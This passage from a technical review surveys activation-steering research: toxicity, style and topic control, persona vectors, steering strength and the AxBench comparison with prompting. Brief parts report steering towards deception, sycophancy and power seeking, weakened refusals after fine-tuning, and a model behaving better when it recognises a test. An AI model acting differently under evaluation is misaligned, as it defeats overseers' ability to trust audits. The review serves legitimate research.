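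One set of examples shows the effect of steering at strengths from 0 to 1. Without steering, the story is about an old man who gathers mushrooms. With the football map at half strength, it is about a woman who plays soccer on Saturday mornings, and at full strength it becomes a history of football in England. Rodríguez and colleagues did not measure whether half the strength produces half as much football, although the examples suggest a gradual increase. A peak near 1 shows that the top of the scale is in the right place, but not that the scale is calibrated.

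Rodríguez and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The test computes the probability the model assigns to each of several given answers and counts the most probable as its choice. Linear-AcT raised accuracy from 21.1 to 26.0 per cent on Gemma and from 25.5 to 33.2 per cent on Llama. ITI reached 24.5 and 30.1 per cent. In Apple's online summary, Rodríguez and colleagues give the gains as "4.9x and 7.5x", but these are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, accuracy rose by about a quarter on Gemma and just under a third on Llama.

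The clearest practical benefit is that an operator can usually leave the strength, λ, at 1. The best strength for ITI was 8 for toxicity in Gemma, 3 for toxicity in Llama and 2 for truthfulness in both, so each new task required a search. The choice of layer still matters, despite the paper's claim that the method is robust to it. Rodríguez and colleagues report that Linear-AcT raised Gemma's truthfulness score to 26.0 when applied to all the normalisation layers, which rescale activations between other operations, but only to 21.7 when applied to the attention layers. ITI, with its strength tuned for each type of layer, scored between 23.2 and 24.5 wherever it was applied.

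None of these text experiments used prompting as a baseline. Researchers outside the group have since tested Activation Transport on topics and toxicity too.

### Styles and unwanted animals in images

For images, Rodríguez and colleagues used FLUX.1-Schnell and a compressed version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), both of which run in four denoising steps. To add a style, they took 2,048 captions of everyday photographs as the source and the same captions with style tags appended as the target. The tags for cyberpunk, for example, included "neon lights" and "rain-soaked streets". They generated pictures from 512 new captions without tags and used CLIP to check whether each one matched "a picture of cyberpunk" better than "a picture of something".

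On SDXL, full-strength Linear-AcT raised the share of pictures in the requested style from about 12 to about 95 per cent, averaged over six styles. The pictures kept about 80 per cent of their similarity to the original caption. ITI also controlled style after some adaptation. It worked best at a strength of 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX, but it tended to exaggerate the style and distort the content. On FLUX, Linear-AcT had only a mild effect in some of the published examples of impressionism, sketch and watercolour.

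The target activations in this test come from prompts, so steering can be expected at most to reproduce the effect of adding the tags. Any advantage must come from the settings between no style and full style. Lowering the guidance, the usual alternative, does not provide these. In one example, Rodríguez and colleagues added art nouveau tags to the prompt and varied the guidance, and low values removed most of the picture's content along with the style. They did not try prompts that ask for "a little" art nouveau.

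Removing something from a picture is a different problem because the prompt itself can cause the failure. Rodríguez and colleagues asked SDXL for a plate with a banana and two pieces of cheese, added that a pink elephant "cannot be seen anywhere", and also listed the pink elephant in the negative prompt. The model still drew one. Stable Diffusion 3 did the same with a cake, and both models also failed with gorillas and white bears. In their online summary, Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that the text encoder may treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words, so that "elephant" has a strong effect and "no" has hardly any.

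They learned to remove the animal using source captions that asked for it, with phrases such as "with a pink elephant in plain view", and target captions that were identical except that they lacked those phrases. The test prompts instead said that the animal was absent. The steering still worked, which fits the bag-of-words explanation, since prompts that ask for an animal and prompts that rule it out should then produce similar activations.

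On SDXL, both Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT removed the animals, and the elephant faded gradually as λ increased. ITI needed a strength of 4 and often removed the rest of the picture too. Results on FLUX were mixed. In several published examples, white bears were still visible at full steering strength, as was a gorilla in one case, and high strengths changed other parts of the image. ITI removed the animals in those examples at a strength of 5.

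The comparison with prompting is limited evidence. The failures of negative prompts are selected pictures, with no count of how often they occur. A user who wants a plate of food without a pink elephant can also leave elephants out of the prompt. The test is more relevant when the user cannot edit the prompt or when the model adds an object nobody asked for, but Rodríguez and colleagues did not test unrequested objects. Removing a gorilla from beside a cake is also easier than removing the wheels from a bicycle, the kind of removal Guo and Du used to test negative prompts.

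### Training all the layers together

Linear-AcT fits each layer to its own target without accounting for the effect on later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, LinEAS, which keeps the straight-line maps but trains them all together. Training minimises the distance between steered source activations and unsteered target activations, summed over all layers. For each activation, the distance is the average squared difference between the sorted steered values and the sorted target values. In the earlier example, it is (1 + 9 + 25)/3 ≈ 11.7 without steering, (4 + 0 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.7 after a mean shift, and 0 after T(a) = 3a − 1.

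Joint training also makes it possible to steer fewer activations. An optional penalty pushes each slope towards 1 and each shift towards 0, which leaves activations that contribute little unchanged. On Qwen-7B, steering about 1 per cent of the activations achieved the same reduction in toxicity with smaller side effects.

The toxicity experiments directly compare steering, prompting and fine-tuning. Every trained method learned from the same 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The prompting method used the instruction "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:". The fine-tuning method was a LoRA trained by reinforcement learning, and the classifier that provided its reward also later scored the results. The table shows the percentage of toxic answers to 2,546 prompts from TET, a collection written to provoke toxic text.

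| Model | Unchanged | Prompt | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1 | 21.0 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 13.4 | 12.3 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6 | 15.7 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2 | 21.2 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 6.6 |

The LoRA had the lowest toxicity on all four models, and on three of them the gap to LinEAS was large. It also lowered MMLU scores no more than LinEAS did on three of the four models. Rodríguez and colleagues describe LinEAS as often on par with the LoRA. That description fits better on the easier RealToxicityPrompts, where LinEAS matched or slightly beat the LoRA on the two smaller models. The LoRA had an unfair advantage, since it was trained on the judgements of the classifier used for scoring and may have learned what that classifier in particular rates as non-toxic. It also took 5,940 seconds to train, compared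 with 564 for LinEAS and 16 for Linear-AcT.

Prompting barely helped, and on RealToxicityPrompts it made three of the four models slightly more toxic. This is weak evidence against prompting in general, because the steered models were probably base models rather than instruction-tuned ones. The paper labels a model it uses as a judge "Instruct" but doesn't use that label for the models it steers.

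Applying contrastive activation addition to every layer at once cut Gemma's MMLU score from 53 to 27, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. This is probably because the residual stream carries each shift forward, so the shifts accumulate when the full difference is added again at every layer. Applying the method to the middle layer alone did little harm but hardly reduced toxicity.

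LinEAS maps were also easier to combine than Linear-AcT maps. The experimenters trained separate maps for day, night, elephant, football and fishing, then applied two of them in sequence. Unlike adding two steering vectors, this depends on the order. Applying 3a − 1 and then a + 2 to an activation a gives 3a + 1, while the reverse order gives 3a + 5. With a single map, the topic appeared in 82 per cent of sentences for Linear-AcT and 73 per cent for LinEAS. With two maps, both topics appeared in only 1.3 per cent of sentences for Linear-AcT, compared with 19 per cent for LinEAS. A prompt naming both topics achieved 17 per cent on the same model, so this result gives little support to Turner and colleagues' hope that steering could combine properties that prompts cannot.

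On images, LinEAS and Linear-AcT had nearly equal CLIP scores for style, 0.30 and 0.29. But when ten people judged which image best blended prompt and style while staying faithful to the original, they chose LinEAS in 63 per cent of 1,000 comparisons and Linear-AcT or ITI in the rest. The final version of *LinEAS*, by Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, also reports that the method beats earlier steering methods at adding and removing concepts in single-step image models.

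### Steering only where it is needed

All of these methods steer every input, including harmless ones. In December 2025 a group that overlaps with the Apple team proposed a remedy, which Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe in its revised form. Their method, DSAS, adds a gate to an existing steering method. At each layer, a small classifier estimates from a token's activations how much they resemble the unwanted examples, as a number h between 0 and 1. The new activation is then

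(1 − h) · original + h · steered

If the original value is 3 and the steered value is 8, a harmless token with h = 0.1 ends up at 3.5 and a suspect token with h = 0.9 ends up at 7.5. The classifier learns from the source examples and a set of control examples that should stay unchanged, with 32 of each in the toxicity experiments. It learns from averages over whole sentences because the tokens have no toxicity labels.

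Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods at the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity by more than 5 per cent or lowering MMLU by more than 3 per cent. On Gemma2-2B, the gate reduced toxic answers to the TET prompts from 6.5 to 2.3 per cent for LinEAS, and from 4.5 to 3.5 per cent for contrastive activation addition. Training the gate and the LinEAS maps together reduced toxic answers to 0.9 per cent in the best version, compared with 18.5 per cent for the unchanged model. On Qwen-7B, the gate helped LinEAS less, reducing toxic answers from 15.6 to 12.8 per cent. This was still worse than the 11.1 per cent for CAST, an earlier method that switches steering on or off depending on the input. The gate helped contrastive activation addition more than it had on Gemma2-2B, reducing toxic answers from 14.2 to 9.8 per cent, the best result on Qwen-7B. These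 figures are not directly comparable with the earlier LinEAS results, because the layers and training settings differ.

In another test, a model was steered away from bananas and towards refusals. Ungated steering also ruined an unrelated fairy tale, turning it into computer code in two of the three examples. With the gate, the fairy tale continued normally even at twice the steering strength. When the prompt was about bananas, the gated models avoided the subject, but the published continuations are not refusals, and one drifts into nonsense about text files.

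The image version of this test used DMD2, a model that makes a picture in one denoising step. The goal was to use contrastive activation addition to blur a picture only if it contained a chosen object, such as a banana, a castle or an astronaut. Steering without the gate blurred all pictures to a similar degree, but adding the gate made those containing the object much blurrier than the others. Steering did not remove the object, though, and the test used only 16 prompts with each object and 16 without it.

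### What carries over between text and images

Tokens in a text and locations in a picture play similar roles in these methods. The experimenter averages over them to learn the steering, then applies it at each one. The gate was more precise in text, where it picked out the tokens at which the model could start writing about bananas. In images it usually detected a banana but not its location, so the blur spread across the whole picture.

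The best place to intervene depends more on the architecture than on whether the output is text or an image. Normalisation layers worked well in both Gemma and the U-Net of SDXL. Llama lacks the normalisation layers that worked best for toxicity in Gemma, and steering its attention layers gave the best results. In FLUX, Rodríguez and colleagues had to steer the outputs of whole blocks to get a strong effect. They also had to leave out the last blocks, because steering those spoiled the image.

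Side effects are harder to measure in images. A drop in a language model's MMLU score shows that it has lost some general ability, whichever topic the steering was meant to affect. The image experiments instead use automatic scores for how well the steered picture fits its caption or how closely it resembles the unsteered picture. These scores can miss differences that people easily see. LinEAS and Linear-AcT scored about the same on resemblance to the unsteered pictures, but people in the user study clearly preferred LinEAS.

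Denoising has no real counterpart in text generation. The noise level falls with each step, so the activations that steering has to match change as the picture forms. Haas and colleagues therefore computed a separate direction for each step. The image models in the Activation Transport, LinEAS and DSAS experiments need at most four steps, so it is unclear how well the same maps would work in a model that takes fifty.

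## Which behaviours of a language model respond to steering

The Activation Transport experiments on text covered only toxicity, topics and truthfulness, a small part of what people might want to control. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to imitating Marie Curie, and compared the results with prompting.

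### Fifty behaviours compared

For each behaviour, Bas and Novak assembled five prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite or for something neutral. They paired each prompt with 20 questions, for 200 examples per behaviour. They used the difference between the two halves' mean activations at layer 15 as the steering vector, and tried strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, how coherent it was, and how relevant it was to the question. The prompting baseline was a short role instruction, "You are" followed by a description of the persona. The table shows average behaviour scores, with prompting applied to the same Llama model.

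| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | sycophancy, deception, power seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Albert Einstein | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering reliably produced double spacing but was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters. Individual behaviours varied even more than the categories. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, but 40 to 60 points lower on Marie Curie and the doctor persona.

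Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. The model scored 89.1 on public figures when prompted, so it has the knowledge, and on their account the steering vector fails to retrieve it. This is plausible for Marie Curie but less so for a pirate, since imitating one takes vocabulary more than facts. Averaging may also contribute, because a difference of means keeps what a hundred answers have in common, such as a tone of voice, and cancels the details that differ between them. The experiment steered only one layer and cannot separate these explanations. Steering narrowly beat prompting on misaligned behaviours, perhaps partly because developers train models to resist prompts that ask for deception.

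Steering also made the answers less relevant and less coherent. Relevance averaged 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials, so they may include trials where the steering was too strong to be useful.

As steering strength increased, the score for the behaviour rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, to nearly zero at the highest strengths. These declines are related, because incoherent text no longer shows a recognisable personality. Only a minority of behaviours, mostly formatting, benefited from stronger steering. In this sweep, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. That conflicts with the table, where personality traits come first, and Bas and Novak do not explain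 the difference. Public figures did worst in both the sweep and the table.

### Predicting which vectors will work

Being able to predict from the training examples whether a vector will work would save a lot of trial and error. Bas and Novak expected better control where the positive and negative examples were further apart, but found no relationship across the 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). However, they describe their measure of this distance inconsistently, in one place as the gap between activations and in another as the gap between the behaviour scores of the training answers. If they used the scores, the result provides little evidence about activations.

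Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion with a measure that also takes scatter into account:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

The ratio divides the squared length of μ, the difference between the means of the positive and negative examples, by the sum of the variances within the two groups. If the means are 2 apart and each group has a total variance of 1, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. With the same gap and a variance of 8 in each group, it drops to 0.25. Across six instruction-tuned models and 38 multiple-choice datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, defined here as the increase in the model's preference for the desired answer per unit of steering strength.

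Vector length may explain part of that correlation, because a longer vector raises the ratio and also pushes harder per unit of strength. But a measure that ignores length, the average cosine similarity between the vector and the individual differences it averages, did nearly as well. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) The conflict with Bas and Novak may be due to differences in the outputs tested as much as differences in the measures, since a multiple-choice test shows a shift in preference even at strengths that would ruin a written answer.

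A vector that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets and compared the model's preference on each question with and without steering. The average effect was positive, but on about a third of the questions steering moved the preference away from the desired answer. That share ranged from 3 per cent on the best dataset to 50 per cent on the worst. It includes every shift in the wrong direction, however small.

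Changing the format of the training prompts did not help. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, and the resulting vectors performed about equally well, even though some were almost unrelated, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Performance did depend on whether the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Braun's longer treatment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), attributes the failures to the method's simplicity, because some behaviours do not correspond to one straight direction and so no fixed vector can represent them well.

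More training data improves steering vectors up to a point. When Bas and Novak steered a model towards a vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger datasets could be applied more strongly before the text collapsed. They suggest that about 10 examples are enough to find the direction and that 100 or more reduce the noise in it. Braun and colleagues similarly found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied widely between random draws, while vectors from 200 to 500 were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Little noise remains beyond a few hundred examples, so the remaining failures must have another cause.

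### From multiple choice to whole texts

Much of the evidence for steering comes from multiple-choice questions, but steering that works on these does not always work when a model writes its own answers. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering settings for four instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice data, then had the same models write open-ended answers to 24 prompts per behaviour. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 4, with no indication of which were steered.

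| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, and steering in either direction increased hallucination. Raj removed 12 of the 288 sets of answers before scoring because each included a text that never ended.

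*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested steering on summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The study used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and computed each steering vector from 100 pairs of texts. Steering changed the topic, sentiment and reading difficulty of the summaries in every dataset. Toxicity barely changed at steering strengths up to 2, probably because of safety training. Above 2, the summaries often turned into repeated toxic words.

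As steering strength increased, the model first invented facts that fit the target, such as happy events that were not in the article when the target was positive sentiment. At higher strengths, it began to repeat words associated with the target. The invented facts are more dangerous in practice because the summary still reads well. Steering for sentiment caused more invention than steering for reading difficulty, presumably because a writer can simplify a text without changing what happens in it.

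Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but on small models it gave weaker control than steering. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Llama 1B averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism. Steering reached 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. On larger models, prompting and steering were about equally strong. Combining them achieved the same shift with less steering. Gemma 12B shifted its sentiment by about 0.5 with an encouraging prompt and a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. Braun and colleagues recommend this combination at moderate strengths. They also tried leaving out the vector whenever the activation already lay further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This preserved the quality of the text but weakened the control.

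Evidence on how steering works in larger or newer models is mixed. In the summarisation tests, larger models tolerated stronger steering. But a forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, reports that when models were steered against facts they had learned, the range of usable strengths was narrower in larger models. Training a model to reason step by step may also affect steering. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found that a direction for cognitive biases controlled an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to a reasoning model with the same architecture.

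### Persona vectors

Bas and Novak took their extraction method from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. The model answers a set of questions twice, once with instructions to show the trait and once with instructions to do the opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of answers. Because the process is automatic, it can in principle produce a vector for any trait someone can describe. *Persona Vectors* tested it mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

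Subtracting a trait's persona vector while the model runs suppresses that trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) ran the original extraction code on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering reduced the scores for sycophancy and hallucination from between 4 and 34 out of 100 to below 6 in every model. Coherence stayed above 89, except when Llama was steered against hallucination at the highest strength, where coherence fell to 40.

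Steering can also reduce a model's general ability, depending on the steering strength. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports MMLU losses of at most 2.25 points in 11 models at the strengths used in its main experiments on moral values. *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) reports a much larger loss when a hallucination vector was subtracted at all layers of a fine-tuned model.

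The same post examines adding the persona vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, which Chen and Arditi call preventative steering. Training on flawed data can push a model's weights towards a trait such as hallucination. If the vector already supplies that trait, fine-tuning doesn't need to change the weights as much in that direction to fit the data. The developer then removes the vector, and the finished model should show less of the trait. This method combines steering with fine-tuning, since the vector influences how the weights change.

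In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was taught 1,000 facts from after its training period. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6 to 93 per cent but also made it hallucinate more, possibly because the model does not distinguish new facts from invented ones, so learning to state one encourages the other. Subtracting the hallucination vector after fine-tuning returned hallucination to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37 per cent. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount while keeping accuracy at 79 per cent, with no loss on MMLU.

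Tang and colleagues also found changes in safety, which MMLU does not measure. They fine-tuned their three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination, while applying preventative steering at strengths from 0 to 3. With the hallucination vector at full strength, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one safety test fell from 61 to 22 per cent in Llama, from 72 to 4 per cent in the smaller Qwen model and from 91 to 6 per cent in the larger one. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, so much of this fall may only have offset that damage. With the sycophancy vector, the share rose slightly in Llama, from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run.

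Preventative steering also suppressed the traits much less in these tests than in Chen and Arditi's. At full strength, hallucination scores were still between 70 and 95, and sycophancy scores between 28 and 76. This could be because Tang and colleagues steered one layer while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, or because the training data differed.

### What a model reports and what it does

A judge that scores written answers for a personality trait measures how the model presents itself, which may not predict how it behaves when it has to make a decision. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four chat models with seven to eight billion parameters, using the same vectors for questionnaires and for decisions. Two questionnaires asked about personality and willingness to take risks. Two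 games measured behaviour. In one, the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon, with a growing chance of losing everything.

They built vectors in nine ways, using four kinds of source: instructions for a specific game, the model's own choices in a game, descriptions of risk-loving people, and general personality profiles. One of the methods based on descriptions followed the persona-vector procedure. To distinguish real effects from chance, they also steered with random vectors and counted an effect only if it exceeded the average random effect by more than 3.5 standard deviations.

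Steering vectors derived from descriptions and personality profiles changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed behaviour in none of 40. Vectors derived from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests, by a median of 42 standard deviations, and had little effect on questionnaire answers. But only 7 per cent of the behavioural effect carried over from one game to the other, so these vectors seem to represent a way of playing one game more than a general taste for risk.

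Only vectors from game instructions affected both behaviour and self-description. But an instruction to take risks by turning over as many cards as possible is also an instruction to prefer large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore computed directions for cues such as quantity, wording and response format, and subtracted each vector's components along them. The instruction vectors then kept 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74 per cent for the vectors from the model's choices. Otherwise, the vectors that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-description. Removing from either kind its overlap with the other left at least 92 per cent of its effect.

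Behaviour and self-report can therefore be controlled independently. Adding a behaviour vector and a self-report vector together moved both in the same direction in 91 per cent of cases. When the sign of the self-report vector was reversed, the models reported one attitude to risk and acted on the opposite one in 77 per cent of cases. The study covers only one trait and single decisions, measured from the probabilities of the possible answers, so longer tasks might give different results. Still, it is a reason for caution about the high personality scores in the 50-behaviour study, which are based on what the model wrote.

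### Choosing the strength

Steering strength affects both how much the target behaviour changes and how much the text degrades. Experimenters usually choose the strength with a sweep, trying a series of values and keeping the best. Choosing only by the target behaviour favours settings that spoil the text, so they add a second condition. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) picks the setting with the highest trait score among those with a coherence score of at least 70.

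Raj instead chooses the strength with the largest effect on behaviour among those that keep the loss of ability within a set limit on each of three benchmarks, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Suppose strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 raise the probability of the desired answer by 0.05, 0.11 and 0.16, and might lower the score on the worst-affected benchmark by up to 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points. With a limit of 3 points, the rule gives a strength of 1.

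Raj applied this rule to seven behaviours in four models, steering each in both directions, for a total of 56 cases, and then tested the chosen settings, unchanged, on new questions. The average gain in behaviour was 0.124, almost the same as the 0.125 on the data used to choose the settings. The limits on lost ability were less reliable. With a budget of 1 point, the rule led to no steering in 32 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 passed both tests on new data. With 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, and with 5 points, 43 of 56. Small test sets make a 1-point limit hard to confirm, so some of the failures at that limit may not reflect real damage.

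A budget also limits losses only in the abilities it covers. At the 3-point setting, accuracy fell by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not among the three benchmarks. That test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrow a method from engineering to set the size of the push at each layer. They show that ordinary difference-of-means steering acts like a proportional controller, which corrects in proportion to the current error. A heater run this way never quite reaches its target temperature, because its output shrinks to nothing as the room approaches the target while heat keeps leaking out. A PID controller adds two terms, one for accumulated past error (the integral) and one for the latest change in the error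 (the derivative). In their version, layers take the place of time:

u(k) = K_p · r(k) + K_i · [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d · [r(k) − r(k−1)]

Here r(k) is the difference of means at layer k, target minus source, and u(k) is the vector that the method adds there. As in Activation Transport, the experimenter can measure r(k) with the earlier layers already steered. The three constants K weight the terms. Suppose r is a single number with values 4, 3 and 2 at the first three layers, and the constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. At the third layer, u = 2 + 0.1 × (4 + 3) + 0.05 × (2 − 3) = 2.65. The integral term adds 0.7 because the error has persisted, and the derivative term subtracts 0.05 because the error is shrinking. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the integral term removes the part of the lasting error that steering can reach, and that the derivative term does not increase the first overshoot.

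On the toxicity task from the Activation Transport experiments, PID reduced toxic continuations from 4.17 to 0.51 per cent on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80 to 0.72 per cent on Llama3-8B. Mean-AcT, the difference-of-means version of Activation Transport, reduced them to 0.68 and 1.21 per cent. With PID, MMLU scores fell by 1.8 points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama, about as much as with Mean-AcT. PID's advantage on Gemma is smaller than the variation between runs, and Rodríguez and colleagues had already reported a result for Mean-AcT close to PID's. The Llama result is more promising, although it also varies widely between runs.

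Raising the integral gain K_i from 0 to 0.05 brought most of the improvement. Large values of K_i made the results unstable when the proportional gain K_p was small, but a small derivative term corrected this. PID replaces one setting with three, and the experimenter still has to run a sweep to choose them. The feedback operates only while the experimenter computes the vectors from training examples. The vectors are fixed during generation, so the method does not adjust the steering strength to the text the model is writing.

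### Use by developers

The best-known public example of a developer steering its own model is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet put online for 24 hours in 2024 as a research demonstration. Anthropic's researchers had found a feature, a combination of neurons, that became active when the Golden Gate Bridge was mentioned. Turning it up made the model talk about the bridge. That October, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) presented a case study on whether the same technique could reduce social biases. Steering may also be useful in audits before release. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, a problem that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran into with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An auditor with access to the activations could try to suppress the model's awareness of the test. *Steering Might Stop Working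 Soon* discusses this use, but steering worked less well in its experiments than its author had expected.

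## Steering, prompting and fine-tuning compared on 500 concepts

Golden Gate Claude showed that one feature can take over a model's answers, but one example cannot show how often steering works or whether a prompt would work better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University, compared twelve methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same test across hundreds of concepts. Prompting scored highest, and steering with autoencoder features got less than a quarter of its score. Other researchers have since used the test to develop steering methods that close most of the gap with prompting.

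### How the test works

The concepts come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote a short description of each autoencoder feature. Wu and colleagues drew 500 descriptions for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model. Typical concepts are rental services and equipment, C++ syntax, and biographical information about a person.

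For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 72 instructions and worked the concept into every answer. The Gemma model supplied another 72 answers without the concept. Generating these examples costs less than one US cent per concept. In the test, the steered model answered ten new instructions at each of 14 steering strengths, in up to 128 tokens per answer. The answers to five of the instructions determined the best strength for that concept, and the answers to the other five determined the score.

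GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers. It gave each one 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (r) and for fluency (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Wu and colleagues show several answers to a question about natural selection, with "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" as the concept. The prompted model compared natural selection to a sculptor. Its ratings were 1, 2 and 2, and its score was their harmonic mean, 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. Steered with an autoencoder feature, the model said that natural selection "was a resounding success" and thanked the participants. That answer received 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 3/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2. A third answer, steered too weakly, explained natural selection without any trace of the concept and received 0, 2 and 1. The ordinary average of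 those ratings is 1, but their harmonic mean is 0, because a rating's reciprocal grows without limit as the rating approaches zero.

A method therefore earns no points for an answer that ignores the concept or repeats it until the text becomes incoherent. A low average mostly reflects the share of answers that scored zero. For example, if every successful answer scored 1.2, an average of 0.191 would mean that about five in six answers scored zero.

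### What each method changes

The prompting baseline adds an instruction before the question, telling the model to include the concept in its answer. GPT-4o-mini writes this instruction, sometimes with examples.

Full fine-tuning trains all the weights on the 72 answers that contain the concept. Because of limited resources, Wu and colleagues did this only for the smaller model and 20 of the concepts. The LoRA adapts weight matrices in four layers. LoReFT, short for low-rank representation fine-tuning, trains a small function that edits the activations of the user's prompt. Since it doesn't change the weights, it is a form of steering, though *AxBench* groups it with the fine-tuning methods.

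The experimenters scale the difference-of-means vector to length one and add it at a strength based on the largest activation they observed for the concept.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. Its encoder converts an activation x into a long list of feature values z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each feature j has a vector dⱼ, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of active features. To steer towards a concept, the experimenters add the vector of the feature whose description matches it. They also tried clamping, the usual technique in Anthropic's work, which fixes zⱼ at a high value. On average, clamping scored lower than addition.

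ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains a single vector w for both detection and steering. To detect a concept, it computes h·w at each token, where h is the activation, and sets negative results to zero. To steer, it averages the k largest detection values in the text, multiplies w by that average and adds the result at every token. If the detection values are 0, 3, 0 and 1 and k is 2, it adds 2w. Training adjusts w to make the example answers more probable and penalizes detection values outside the top k. Once w is trained, the operator adds αw, as with any other steering vector.

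### The first ranking

The table shows average scores at layer 20, on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting barely beat LoReFT and full fine-tuning on the smaller model. It led by a wide margin only on the 9-billion-parameter model, which is better at following instructions. Steering results also depended heavily on the choice of layer. ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at layer 10 of the smaller model but only 0.401 at layer 31 of the larger one.

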